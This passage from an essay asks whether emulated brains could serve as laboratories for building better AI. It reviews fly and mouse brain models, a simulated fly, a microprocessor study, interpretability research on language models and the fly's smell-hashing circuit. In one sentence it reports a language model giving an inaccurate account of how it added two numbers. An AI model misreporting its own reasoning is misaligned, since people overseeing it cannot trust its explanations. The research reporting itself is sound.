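The model's failures also suggested what it was missing. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so in a fly it may work by reducing that neuron's inhibition of other cells. In the model, no neuron fires unless something excites it, so the second neuron was already silent and inhibiting it had no effect. The model also got a cell type called Usnea wrong, possibly because Usnea signals with neuropeptides, slow-acting chemicals that the model omits. When the team disabled a gene in Usnea cells that is needed to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced.

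For the laboratory proposal, the whole model counts as one drastic simplification. Real neurons differ in shape, chemistry and electrical behaviour, but Shiu and colleagues replaced them all with copies of a single simple unit. The model still reproduced some feeding and grooming reflexes, so much of the detail inside a fly's neurons may not matter for those behaviours. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes that brains have levels below which details can be ignored. But these reflexes are short paths from sensation to movement, and the model's failures suggest that other behaviour depends on details it leaves out.

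### Finding out which details matter

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) simplified further in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, using 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome supplied the wiring but not each neuron's response speed or resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse. The team assumed that neurons of the same type are alike, which reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers.

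They set those 734 numbers by training the model on video clips. A small additional network estimated from the model's activity how things in the clips were moving, and a standard machine-learning method adjusted the numbers to reduce the errors. The training used no recordings of a fly's neurons. The team trained 50 such models from different starting points and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a cell responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light for all 32 cell types where experimenters knew the answer. They also identified the fly's known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells.

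The team then removed information to see what the predictions required. When they kept the wiring but chose the 734 numbers at random, the models still predicted the preferences for light and dark correctly but did poorly on motion. Models trained on only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells, made poor predictions in general. Models given the individual connections but not the number of synapses in each could predict that a cell responds to motion in a particular direction, but not which direction.

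They also tried giving different cell types the same internal properties. T4 and T5 cells each come in four subtypes, which respond to motion up, down, left and right. Sharing properties across the four subtypes did not make the predictions worse, which suggests that the subtypes respond to different directions because of their wiring. But when the team gave all the excitatory types one set of properties and all the inhibitory types another, the predictions became about as bad as with random numbers. A useful description of this circuit can apparently ignore some distinctions between cell types but not most of them. The detail needed also depends on what is being explained, since a model too crude to explain motion detection may still explain responses to light and dark well.

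The 50 models had the same wiring and were trained on the same task, but they did not all work the same way. In the group that did best on the task, a subtype called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in a real fly. In another group, it responded to downward motion because two of the cell types that send input to T4c had swapped roles, yet the task error was only slightly higher (5.316 compared with 5.297). An engineer who had only the second group would have found a motion detector that works but isn't the fly's. Ruling it out requires a measurement from a living fly, though a single measurement of T4c is enough.

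Wiring is more informative when each neuron connects to few others. Lappalainen and colleagues showed this with artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They treated each network as an unknown brain, gave a second network the same wiring, trained it on the same digits, and compared corresponding neurons. When the networks had 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between corresponding neurons was 0.85. At 80%, it was 0.38 unless the second network also had rough estimates of each connection's strength. Real brains are sparsely connected, so this result is encouraging for attempts to work from connectomes.

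### Experiments on a mouse that isn't there

Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain, but a model can be useful for some experiments without it. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the animals watched videos. They trained an artificial neural network on eight of the mice to predict each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed. Adapting the network to a new mouse then took less than half an hour of recording, while a network trained from scratch needed more than an hour to predict as accurately.

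Neuroscientists call such a model a digital twin. This one could predict responses to kinds of images it had never trained on, such as moving dots. Many neurons in visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. For the 11% with the strongest preference, the twin's estimate of that angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

The team also made a twin of one mouse. Other researchers later sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of that mouse's visual cortex to map its connections. The mouse is dead, but people can still show its twin new images to predict how the mouse's neurons would have responded. This removes one of the main limits on research with living animals, that experimenters must choose their questions before the animal dies.

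In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used a similar model to design experiments that they then ran on living mice. On the first day they showed a mouse 5,100 photographs and recorded its neurons. Overnight they trained a model on the recordings and used it to create 20 images for each neuron. The images had to differ from one another as much as possible while still producing, in the model, at least 85% of the response to that neuron's best image. On the second day they showed these images to the same mouse. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image. Some shortfall from 85% is unsurprising, because a search for images with a high predicted response tends to find ones for which the prediction is too high.

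The images revealed that, for many neurons, the part of the scene that the neuron responds to falls into two halves, which standard tests had missed. One half has to contain a fixed pattern, while the other can contain any piece of a particular texture. Such a neuron might help a mouse find the edges of objects. Ding and colleagues also searched more than 41 million pieces of natural photographs and found that only 0.006% would excite these neurons as strongly as these images. Showing all of those pieces to a mouse at the pace of their own recordings would take about 14 months without a break.

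Not everyone checks the results in animals. For *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, researchers screened more than a million images per neuron in digital twins, and they acknowledge that their conclusions rest heavily on the models. Twins can also behave differently from the brains they model. In the twin used for *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, neurons seemed to respond to places closer to the centre of the screen than conventional measurements indicated, perhaps because of how the network was designed.

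More importantly for reverse engineering, such a twin is a simulation, not an emulation. Its internal layers are a common design from computer vision and don't correspond to the mouse's neurons and synapses. A researcher can show it anything and replay any moment, but if she disables part of it, she learns about the artificial network, not the mouse. The twin also covers only passive viewing. The mice could run on a treadmill while they watched, but nothing they did changed the videos.

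### The worm, and the problem of learning

Wiring and computing power have not been enough to emulate even the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues count ten complete ones since then. Models built on these connectomes, some with simulated bodies, reproduce particular behaviours such as crawling, but none is a faithful copy of a worm.

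The connectome does not by itself give the strength of a connection, or even whether it excites or inhibits. Some signals also bypass synapses. Shiu and colleagues point to experiments in which a worm's anatomical wiring was a poor guide to how activity spreads, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Passive recordings don't determine the connection strengths either, since many different sets of strengths can produce the same activity.

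Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to stimulate neurons one by one, in the worm and other small animals, and measure how every other neuron responds. The result would be an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the rest. This would be a huge job in a fly, though perhaps not a hopeless one. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests, from an analysis of the fly's wiring, that the fly's neural activity is best described by small groups of neurons that have little effect on one another. If that is right, researchers could study each group separately, and a reverse engineer could simplify each one separately too. Only experiments on living flies can confirm this prediction.

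None of the fly and mouse models described above learns as an animal does, so they are frozen emulations at best. Machine learning set the 734 numbers in the model of fly vision and everything in the mouse twin, but this was a way to fit the models and doesn't explain how flies and mice learn. A researcher might use such a model to find out why the mouse in the maze turned left, but not how it would learn to turn right. This is a serious gap for the laboratory proposal, because the brain's way of learning may be one of the things most worth extending.

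### A fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to wipe dust off its antennae, and then eats. Wright reported in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that Alex Wissner-Gross, one of the company's founders, called the system "a copy of a biological brain". The company also claimed that its virtual neurons matched the firing of real ones with 95% accuracy. That figure may come from the feeding experiment, in which 101 of 106 predictions (95%) were correct. If so, it measures how often the model correctly predicted whether activating a cell type moves the proboscis, not how closely the firing of its neurons matches a fly's.

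Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something much more modest, a combination of existing parts. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. The visual system is the model by Lappalainen and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back.

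The wiring determines only how signals travel from the senses to a few output neurons. When the simulated legs touch sugar, taste neurons fire, activity spreads through the connectome, and the output neuron MN9 may fire. Virtual dust acts on touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae in a similar way. The wiring plays no part beyond those outputs. Eon's engineers decided by hand how much a given neuron's firing should change the fly's speed or direction, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that work, and *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the simulation contains none of them. The simulated fly has a visual system, but Eon describes its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

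Neuroscientists quickly objected. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues connected a model of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. They called it *The digital sphinx*, and because the fly walked, they used it to show that realistic walking is not evidence of a realistic brain. Srinivas Turaga, one of the builders of the model of fly vision, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body this way. Shiu largely agreed, and said that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

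Accounts differ on how much training the system involved. According to The Transmitter, Eon used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to join the parts. Eon's account mentions controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand, and Wissner-Gross denied that the fly was a product of reinforcement learning. Outsiders could not easily check. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted at the time that the code for the brain was public but the code connecting it to the body was not.

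*The digital sphinx* has weaknesses too. In the reviews published with it, one reviewer asked why Brunton's team had not shuffled the worm's wiring or replaced it with a random network, which would have shown directly whether the worm's brain contributed anything. Another pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring might supply a useful rhythm for walking. That reviewer also asked how anyone could have recognised the model as meaningless if its builders had not made it that way on purpose.

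Shuffling the wiring is one answer, and it separates the stronger part of Eon's system from the weaker. The sphinx is a good argument against drawing conclusions from how the fly walks, since a trained controller does the walking. It says much less about the path from sugar to MN9, which failed in 99 of 100 simulations when Shiu and colleagues shuffled it. But they had published that result in 2024, well before Eon's video, and adding a body did not make the brain any more accurate. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, argues that proper validation would have to look at the activity of circuits inside the brain, and not only at what the body does. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had told the company not to say that it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

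### How much of the laboratory exists?

Premise 1 requires a working emulation of a human brain that learns. None of the animal models described here is a working emulation that learns, even of its own species' brain. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten features. No model did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

The tools for premise 2 are further along, but only for some animals. For the fly, researchers can record every variable in a model of the whole central brain, silence any neuron, and compare the results with living flies. They have begun to find out which details a circuit can do without. None of the work above has replaced a region of a working model with a short program and shown that the simulated animal's behaviour survives. Larval zebrafish may become a better subject, because researchers can record most of the living brain and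 expect to have its full connectome soon. Zebrafish models already reproduce how the fish hold their eyes steady and how they swim to keep up with moving scenery.

Work on mammals is much further behind. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail contains about 120,000 neurons, and people have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of them. Some simulations have as many neurons as a human brain, but they use simplified neurons and were built to test computers.

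A bigger connectome would not by itself close this gap. Tissue from a dead brain can stay under a microscope for as long as the work takes, but physical limits make it hard to record most of the neurons in a living mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult. They propose to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, and then to apply the same rules to mammals. If that works, most of the neurons in an emulated mouse will follow rules that nobody has checked in those cells. A researcher who silenced part of the emulated brain and saw the emulated mouse turn right would still have to find out whether a real mouse would do the same.

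## Does complete access to a working system lead to understanding it?

According to premise 2, researchers who can experiment freely on an emulated brain will find abstractions that account for some of its intelligence. Nobody can test this on a whole brain yet, but people have tried something similar on a 1970s computer chip and on the artificial neural networks behind modern AI, both of which can be inspected completely.

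### Neuroscience on a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502 processor as if it were an unfamiliar animal. This chip ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and an almost identical one ran Atari's game console. Engineers understand it thoroughly, so the results of neuroscientific methods could be checked against how the chip actually works.

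Another group, Visual6502, had already copied the chip. They dissolved its packaging in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections, partly with software and partly by hand. As with the adder, they could then simulate the chip without knowing what its circuits were for. The simulation runs real games and gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

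Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. The chip only started each game, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play.

Any student of computer engineering learns the right answer. The chip reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. It may send numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit and save the result. Then it reads the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders like the one described earlier, built from logic gates, which are made of transistors.

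The team started with ablation, forcing one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Forcing on any one of another 186 stopped exactly one game, so a neuroscientist might conclude that the chip had a few dozen transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*.

Suppose one transistor handles a carry in an adder, and of three games tested, only *Donkey Kong* happens to need that carry while it starts up. Disabling the transistor will then stop only *Donkey Kong*. The experiment would correctly show that the game needs the transistor, but a fourth game might need it too, and the result wouldn't indicate that the transistor is used for addition.

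Recordings were misleading in a similar way. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by what makes it fire, so Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and compared the spikes with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, but none of the five best examples, whose functions were known, was directly involved in setting the brightness. The transistors were probably just busier at some stages of the game than at others.

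When the team averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, they found rhythms that differed from region to region, much as they do in brain tissue. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation. The team then tested statistically whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's, which revealed some real influences but missed others. They also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns. Two matched the chip's clock signals, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals matter, but a person could know about them without knowing that the chip follows instructions.

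Most of these results were accurate measurements, but they didn't reveal the hierarchy that makes the chip intelligible, from instructions down to registers, adders and gates. Jonas and Kording give several reasons. Starting a game mixes many operations together, so no experiment isolated a single operation. The methods looked for simple statistical relationships, not nested parts. The analysis also didn't begin with a theory. If researchers had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

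### Would a brain be any easier?

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. Brains work more slowly, do far more in parallel, and evolved rather than being designed by a small team. But most of the differences ought to make the chip easier to understand. It is tiny, contains no randomness, and has one type of transistor, where a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

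A better reply is that the team chose not to run simple programs of their own on the chip, because nobody can do the equivalent with an animal. With an emulated brain, a researcher could disconnect a region and give it any input. Jonas and Kording think it might be possible to find an adder in the chip this way, provided that the researcher already understood binary numbers and could control the inputs and outputs. So their study is good evidence against collecting a lot of data and expecting standard statistics to explain it. It is weaker evidence against testing definite ideas about what a region does, though researchers would need to have those ideas first.

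Randal Koene argues for collecting low-level data by comparing the brain to a processor. He says that inferring a brain's high-level functions from behaviour is like trying to learn how a processor works from a few chosen programs. The 6502, for example, has a special mode for adding decimal digits. If none of the chosen programs used it, the chip's behaviour wouldn't reveal it, but anyone who traced the wiring could find the transistors for it. This is a good argument for scanning a brain in detail before trying to copy it. It doesn't help much with premise 2, since Jonas and Kording had all of the chip's low-level structure and still needed something more to understand it.

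Koene may be asking for less than premise 2 requires. When Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, asked about the assumptions behind emulation, Koene wondered aloud whether making a good model of something counts as understanding it, and said that in biology this is increasingly the measure. His own plan is to divide the brain into small boxes, find a function that turns each box's incoming signals into its outgoing ones, and join the functions together. He cites the work of Ted Berger, who built an experimental prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Berger's models use a Volterra expansion, which in its basic form is

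y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(i)·x(t−i) + Σ k₂(i,j)·x(t−i)·x(t−j) + …

Here x is the input, y is the output, and the k's are numbers the modeller fits to recordings. If the box's output depends on the last 100 time steps, the terms with two inputs need 5,050 numbers, and the terms with three need 171,700. Such a model could replace damaged tissue, but someone who wanted to improve the patient's memory would learn little from the numbers.

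Someone can have a detailed simulation of a brain without understanding how the brain is organised, just as someone can follow every instruction a processor executes without seeing how the program is organised. An essay in The New Atlantis makes this comparison, but it does not cover the experiments that a simulation makes possible.

Koene offers one reason to expect the brain to have readable parts. He thinks it has extensive mechanisms for keeping its activity predictable, such as groups of neurons that fire redundantly, so that its regions can communicate reliably. If so, the signals between regions should be simpler and steadier than the activity inside them, and a researcher would know where to divide the brain into parts.

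In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij object to the idea of reverse-engineering a mind because nobody engineered it. They also distinguish copying a substance from copying a computer. European alchemists copied Chinese porcelain by searching for ingredients and methods that gave a material with the same properties. But two computers can do the same job with different internal workings, so a resemblance between a model and a brain doesn't show that they compute in the same way. That warning is sound, and it applies to anyone who treats a match with brain recordings as an explanation. However, the fact that nobody engineered the mind doesn't mean its parts have no discoverable functions. Nobody chose the individual weights of an artificial neural network either, and researchers have worked out what some of them do.

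One response is to practise on systems where the answer is already known. Jonas was quoted in Communications of the ACM as saying he hoped to extend the test to much larger chip designs. Carboncopies, Koene's foundation, now generates synthetic brains for its Brain Emulation Challenge so that researchers can find out where their reconstruction methods fail. This tests whether they have recovered the right structure and function, but their understanding of the result is harder to score.

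### The same wiring, doing different things

A wiring diagram may be complete and still leave open what a circuit does. A single neuron that excites itself is enough to show this. Its activity x changes according to

τ · dx/dt = −x + tanh(g·w·x)

where τ sets the speed, w is the strength of the neuron's connection to itself, g is its gain (how steeply it responds to input), and tanh is a curve that levels off at 1. Let w be 1, and suppose a brief input pushes x up to 0.5. If g is 0.5, the activity fades to zero. If g is 2, it rises to about 0.96 and stays there, so the neuron has a memory of the input. A map of connections might show w, but it wouldn't show g.

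Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how many recordings it takes to settle such questions. They used an artificial network, the teacher, in place of a brain with a known connectome. A second network, the student, received the teacher's wiring but not the gains and other properties of its neurons. They adjusted those properties until the student's activity matched recordings from some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers used the wiring of real fly circuits, one for movement in larvae and one that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

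Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance. The number needed depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity combined, not on how many neurons it had. If a thousand neurons always rise and fall together, recording a few of them is enough to know what the rest are doing. Without the teacher's wiring, the student could not predict the unrecorded neurons. The theory can also be used to identify which neurons are most worth recording.

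This is encouraging for mammals, whose neurons people can map after death but cannot record in full. However, a result "well above chance" falls far short of a faithful copy, and the students had the advantage of using the same kind of equations as their teachers. It is also unknown how many independent patterns a whole human brain produces. A brain with decades of memories and skills presumably needs far more than the few required by a network that only tracks direction.

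All this bears on premise 1, because it concerns how to build the emulation. Once the emulation works, every gain can be read from a file, but explaining how it works raises a similar ambiguity. Lappalainen and colleagues' models of fly vision showed that networks with the same wiring, trained on the same task, can use different mechanisms. Even full access to a single network may not reveal its mechanism. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They often found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted the same circuit.

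The fact that two explanations can fit everything observed so far may matter less than it seems to for someone trying to improve an emulation. The explanations can still predict different results from a change, and she can make that change in the emulation and see what happens. But she can't test explanations that nobody has thought of.

### A short recipe with a long result

Researchers may have been looking for the wrong kind of explanation. In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (the same Kording who studied the chip) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and its knowledge of objects is spread among them. They conclude that such a network is far easier to understand through the code that produced it than through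 its trained weights, and they conjecture that the same is true of brains.

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has about 60 million weights. Printed at 500 to a page, they would fill 120,000 pages, while the program that created them fits on a few. The weights can be compressed somewhat, but there is no reason to expect a page of text to capture what every kind of dog looks like, because that takes a great deal of information.

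The short description has three parts. The architecture is how the units connect before training. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the share of pictures labelled correctly. The learning rule specifies how each weight changes in response to errors. Engineers also alter these parts when they want a better network. They can add layers or change the learning rule without knowing what any weight does, then train the new network from the beginning.

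If Lillicrap and Kording are right, premise 2 is most plausible for abstractions about how a brain learns and develops, and least plausible for those about what a particular adult brain has learned. A researcher who fully explained how one woman's cortex stores the layout of Lisbon would have nothing to extend, but a researcher who discovered how that cortex learns a city's layout from a few walks might be able to build something that learns faster.

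The conjecture has two weaknesses. It leaves out the training data, which for AlexNet were 1.2 million labelled photographs and for a person would be the experiences of childhood. The recipe for a brain may also be long. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that animals learn less than people suppose, because evolution has built much of their ability into the wiring they are born with. A foal, for example, can stand soon after birth. If much of human intelligence is also in the initial wiring, the architecture would be the longest part of the recipe, and perhaps consist of many special arrangements.

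An emulation that learns needs its update rules from the start, so its builders would have to discover that part of the recipe by other means before they could use the emulation as a laboratory. The laboratory could still show what the rules achieve together, such as what objective they serve, if any. Researchers could know the rules without knowing this, just as they could know how a transistor switches without knowing that the chip is adding. An adult brain might also be a poor place to study the initial architecture, because years of growth and pruning have altered it.

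### Networks that anyone can open

Artificial neural networks are the closest existing test of premise 2. Researchers can read every weight and activation, repeat any run exactly, and disable any part of the network. They also know the training procedure, because people wrote it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how these networks work internally, might one day help people understand detailed models of whole brains, though it calls the idea speculative.

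Complete access to a small network can lead to an excellent understanding of it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add modulo 113, as if on a clock face with 113 positions. It converts each number to angles, combines them using trigonometric identities, and reads off the answer. Someone looking for columns and carries like those in the adder would not have found them.

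Large language models are much harder to understand. A single unit in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated jobs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a way to deal with this in two papers published in March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Its researchers trained a replacement for part of a model to do approximately the same work using millions of "features". Only a small fraction of these are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme. For a given prompt, the researchers then drew a diagram, called an attribution graph, of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They tested these diagrams by suppressing or inserting features in the original model.

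When the model was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to give Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became Sacramento. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ended with that word. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. When a user asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one.

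These are abstractions of the kind premise 2 needs, and they came from a system that nobody designed part by part. But the researchers reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller research model, their best replacement chose the same next word as the original about half the time. For each prompt they studied, they added the remaining error back as an unexplained quantity. They also reused the original model's attention pattern, which determines which earlier words each word draws on, so the graphs do not explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours to analyse.

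A later paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), explained in more depth how a Claude model predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters in the line as a position on a curve in the space of its activity. Parts of the model rotate that curve against a second curve that represents the line's width, and so detect when the next word will not fit. The team found that this geometric account was simpler than a list of separate features, so even researchers with complete access to a model can start with a needlessly complicated description.

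Another approach is to train networks that are easier to understand. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But the sparse models needed at least a hundred times as much computing power. This approach isn't available for brain emulation, which has to copy the wiring the brain already has. The brain's sparse connections may make it easier to understand, though they weren't trained for that purpose.

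In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and towards narrower methods that help with practical problems. The team made this change even though it had better access to these networks than any neuroscientist has to a brain. Its decision doesn't show that complete reverse-engineering is impossible.

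Premise 2 matters to the wider argument only if the abstractions can help someone build a better system. The Anthropic papers do not report a more capable model built from the circuits they traced, but at least two other findings did help engineers. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came next. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues then used a small test inspired by induction heads to diagnose why a kind of network that needs less computation was bad at language, and designed a new layer that passed the test. A small model that combined this layer with two ordinary attention layers predicted text slightly better than a standard model.

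Timothée Darcet and colleagues had a similar success with images in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). They found that large networks were using a few patches of dull background as scratch space, which spoiled the information about those patches. Giving the networks spare slots for this purpose fixed the problem and made them better at tasks such as locating objects.

In both cases, a fairly small discovery was enough, and most of the network remained unexplained. That supports the modest wording of premise 2, which requires only some abstractions. Both discoveries led to a change in the architecture and fresh training, and neither required editing knowledge in a finished network, as one would expect from Lillicrap and Kording's argument. However, the gains were small, and most of the progress in language models has come from more computing power, more data and better training methods,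 usually found by trial and error.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that natural systems, including minds, get harder to understand as scientists learn more about them, because describing them takes more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. They thought the brain was an extreme case because evolution had refined each circuit for its own purpose, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays. In their view, faster computers would not help much without a scientific understanding of cognition, which would come slowly.

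Ray Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain can't be that complicated, because the genome is too small to describe it. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes. Kurzweil estimated that it would shrink to about 50 million bytes without its repetitions, and that about half of those bytes concern the brain. Listing where each of the brain's synapses goes would take roughly a million times as much space as the uncompressed genome, so the genes can't specify every circuit separately. He concluded that the brain must consist of a limited number of patterns repeated many times, with learning supplying the rest.

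PZ Myers had already objected to an earlier version of this argument. Genes make proteins, and a brain results from the interactions of those proteins, the cells and their surroundings as an embryo grows. Someone who had only the genome would have to work out all of those interactions to arrive at a brain, which can be very hard even though the genome is short.

The chip has the identical transistors that Allen and Greaves thought made computers simple, yet neuroscientific methods failed to explain it. This weakens both their argument and Kurzweil's reply, because repeated parts don't guarantee that anyone can understand the whole. A language model is an even clearer case. It consists of similar layers, and an engineer can describe its architecture in a few pages, yet researchers with complete access explained only part of how it processes a short sentence.

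The complexity brake that Allen and Greaves describe does seem to apply to what a mind has already learned. Anthropic's researchers needed hours to trace each circuit, and each one explained only one kind of behaviour. Knowing how a model finds the capital of Texas did little to explain how it finds a rhyme. Kurzweil's argument is stronger when applied to how a brain learns. The genome limits how much evolution can have specified, so a description of how a brain learns may be far shorter than any description of what it knows. The brake would then apply mostly to knowledge that an improver would not need to understand.

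That doesn't make the recipe easy to find. Engineers wrote the recipe for every artificial network described here before training began, so interpretability research has mostly tested whether people can explain a trained network when they already know how it was trained. Recovering an unknown learning rule from a finished network is a different task, so success at tracing circuits is little evidence that anyone could recover a brain's learning rule.

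## Have principles taken from brains made better machines?

Premise 3 is that people or emulations can improve on abstractions found in a brain and build a more intelligent system. Nobody has yet had an abstraction from a whole emulation to try this with. But engineers have borrowed ideas from neuroscience since the 1940s, so we can look at how principles taken from brains have worked in machines. The fruit fly's sense of smell is a good first example because its algorithm is simple enough to work through by hand.

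### How a fly labels a smell

A fly that finds sugar near a smell should approach that smell next time, even though no two whiffs are exactly alike. *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) describes how the fly's brain does this in three steps.

The fly has 50 types of smell receptor, so a smell starts as a list of 50 firing rates. The circuit scales this list so that its average is about the same for every smell, which keeps the fly from mistaking a strong whiff for a different smell. It then spreads the 50 signals over about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up about six of the signals, apparently chosen more or less at random. Finally, an inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% of the Kenyon cells. The hundred or so that keep firing are the fly's tag for the smell.

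A smaller version has six signals and eight Kenyon cells. Each cell adds two of the signals, and only the two most active cells are kept. Suppose odour A gives the signals 9, 1, 5, 2, 1 and 0, which total 18. A whiff twice as strong gives 18, 2, 10, 4, 2 and 0, and scaling the total back to 18 restores the original list. The table shows odour A and three others after scaling. Each column headed by a sum is one Kenyon cell, so the cell "1+4" adds the first and fourth signals.

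| Odour | Signals 1 to 6 | 1+4 | 2+5 | 1+3 | 3+6 | 2+6 | 4+5 | 1+5 | 3+4 | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 1+3 and 1+4 |
| B | 8, 2, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 1+3 and 1+4 |
| C | 7, 1, 3, 0, 6, 1 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 13 | 3 | 1+5 and 1+3 |
| D | 1, 7, 0, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2+6 and 2+5 |

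Odours A and B are nearly the same and get the same tag. Odour C is partly similar to A and shares one active cell with it, while D shares none. If the fly finds sugar with odour A, the synapses from A's two active cells to the neurons controlling approach and avoidance change. Odour B will then attract the fly too, and the fly will respond to D as before.

Computer scientists already called a function like this a locality-sensitive hash. It gives similar items similar codes, so a program looking for pictures of elephants can compare short codes instead of whole pictures. In the standard method, the program multiplies each number in the item by a random weight, adds up the products, and repeats this a few times with new weights. In a press release from the Salk Institute (2017), Dasgupta said it had never occurred to him that nature might use similar operations. He and his colleagues could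 recognise the fly's circuit as a hash because other people had already invented hashing. Jonas and Kording had made much the same point about finding the adders in their chip.

### From smells to pictures

In the fly's method, unlike the standard one, each cell only does addition, and uses only a small share of the inputs. The method also produces many more numbers than it starts with and keeps only the largest. To turn it into a program, Dasgupta and colleagues replaced the 50 receptors with however many numbers described an item, and had each artificial Kenyon cell add up a random tenth of them.

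One of their tests used pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. To make a code of length 4, the standard method does 4 rounds of 784 multiplications and 784 additions, or 6,272 operations. An artificial Kenyon cell needs only about 78 additions, so with about the same number of operations the fly's method can use 80 cells and keep the 4 most active.

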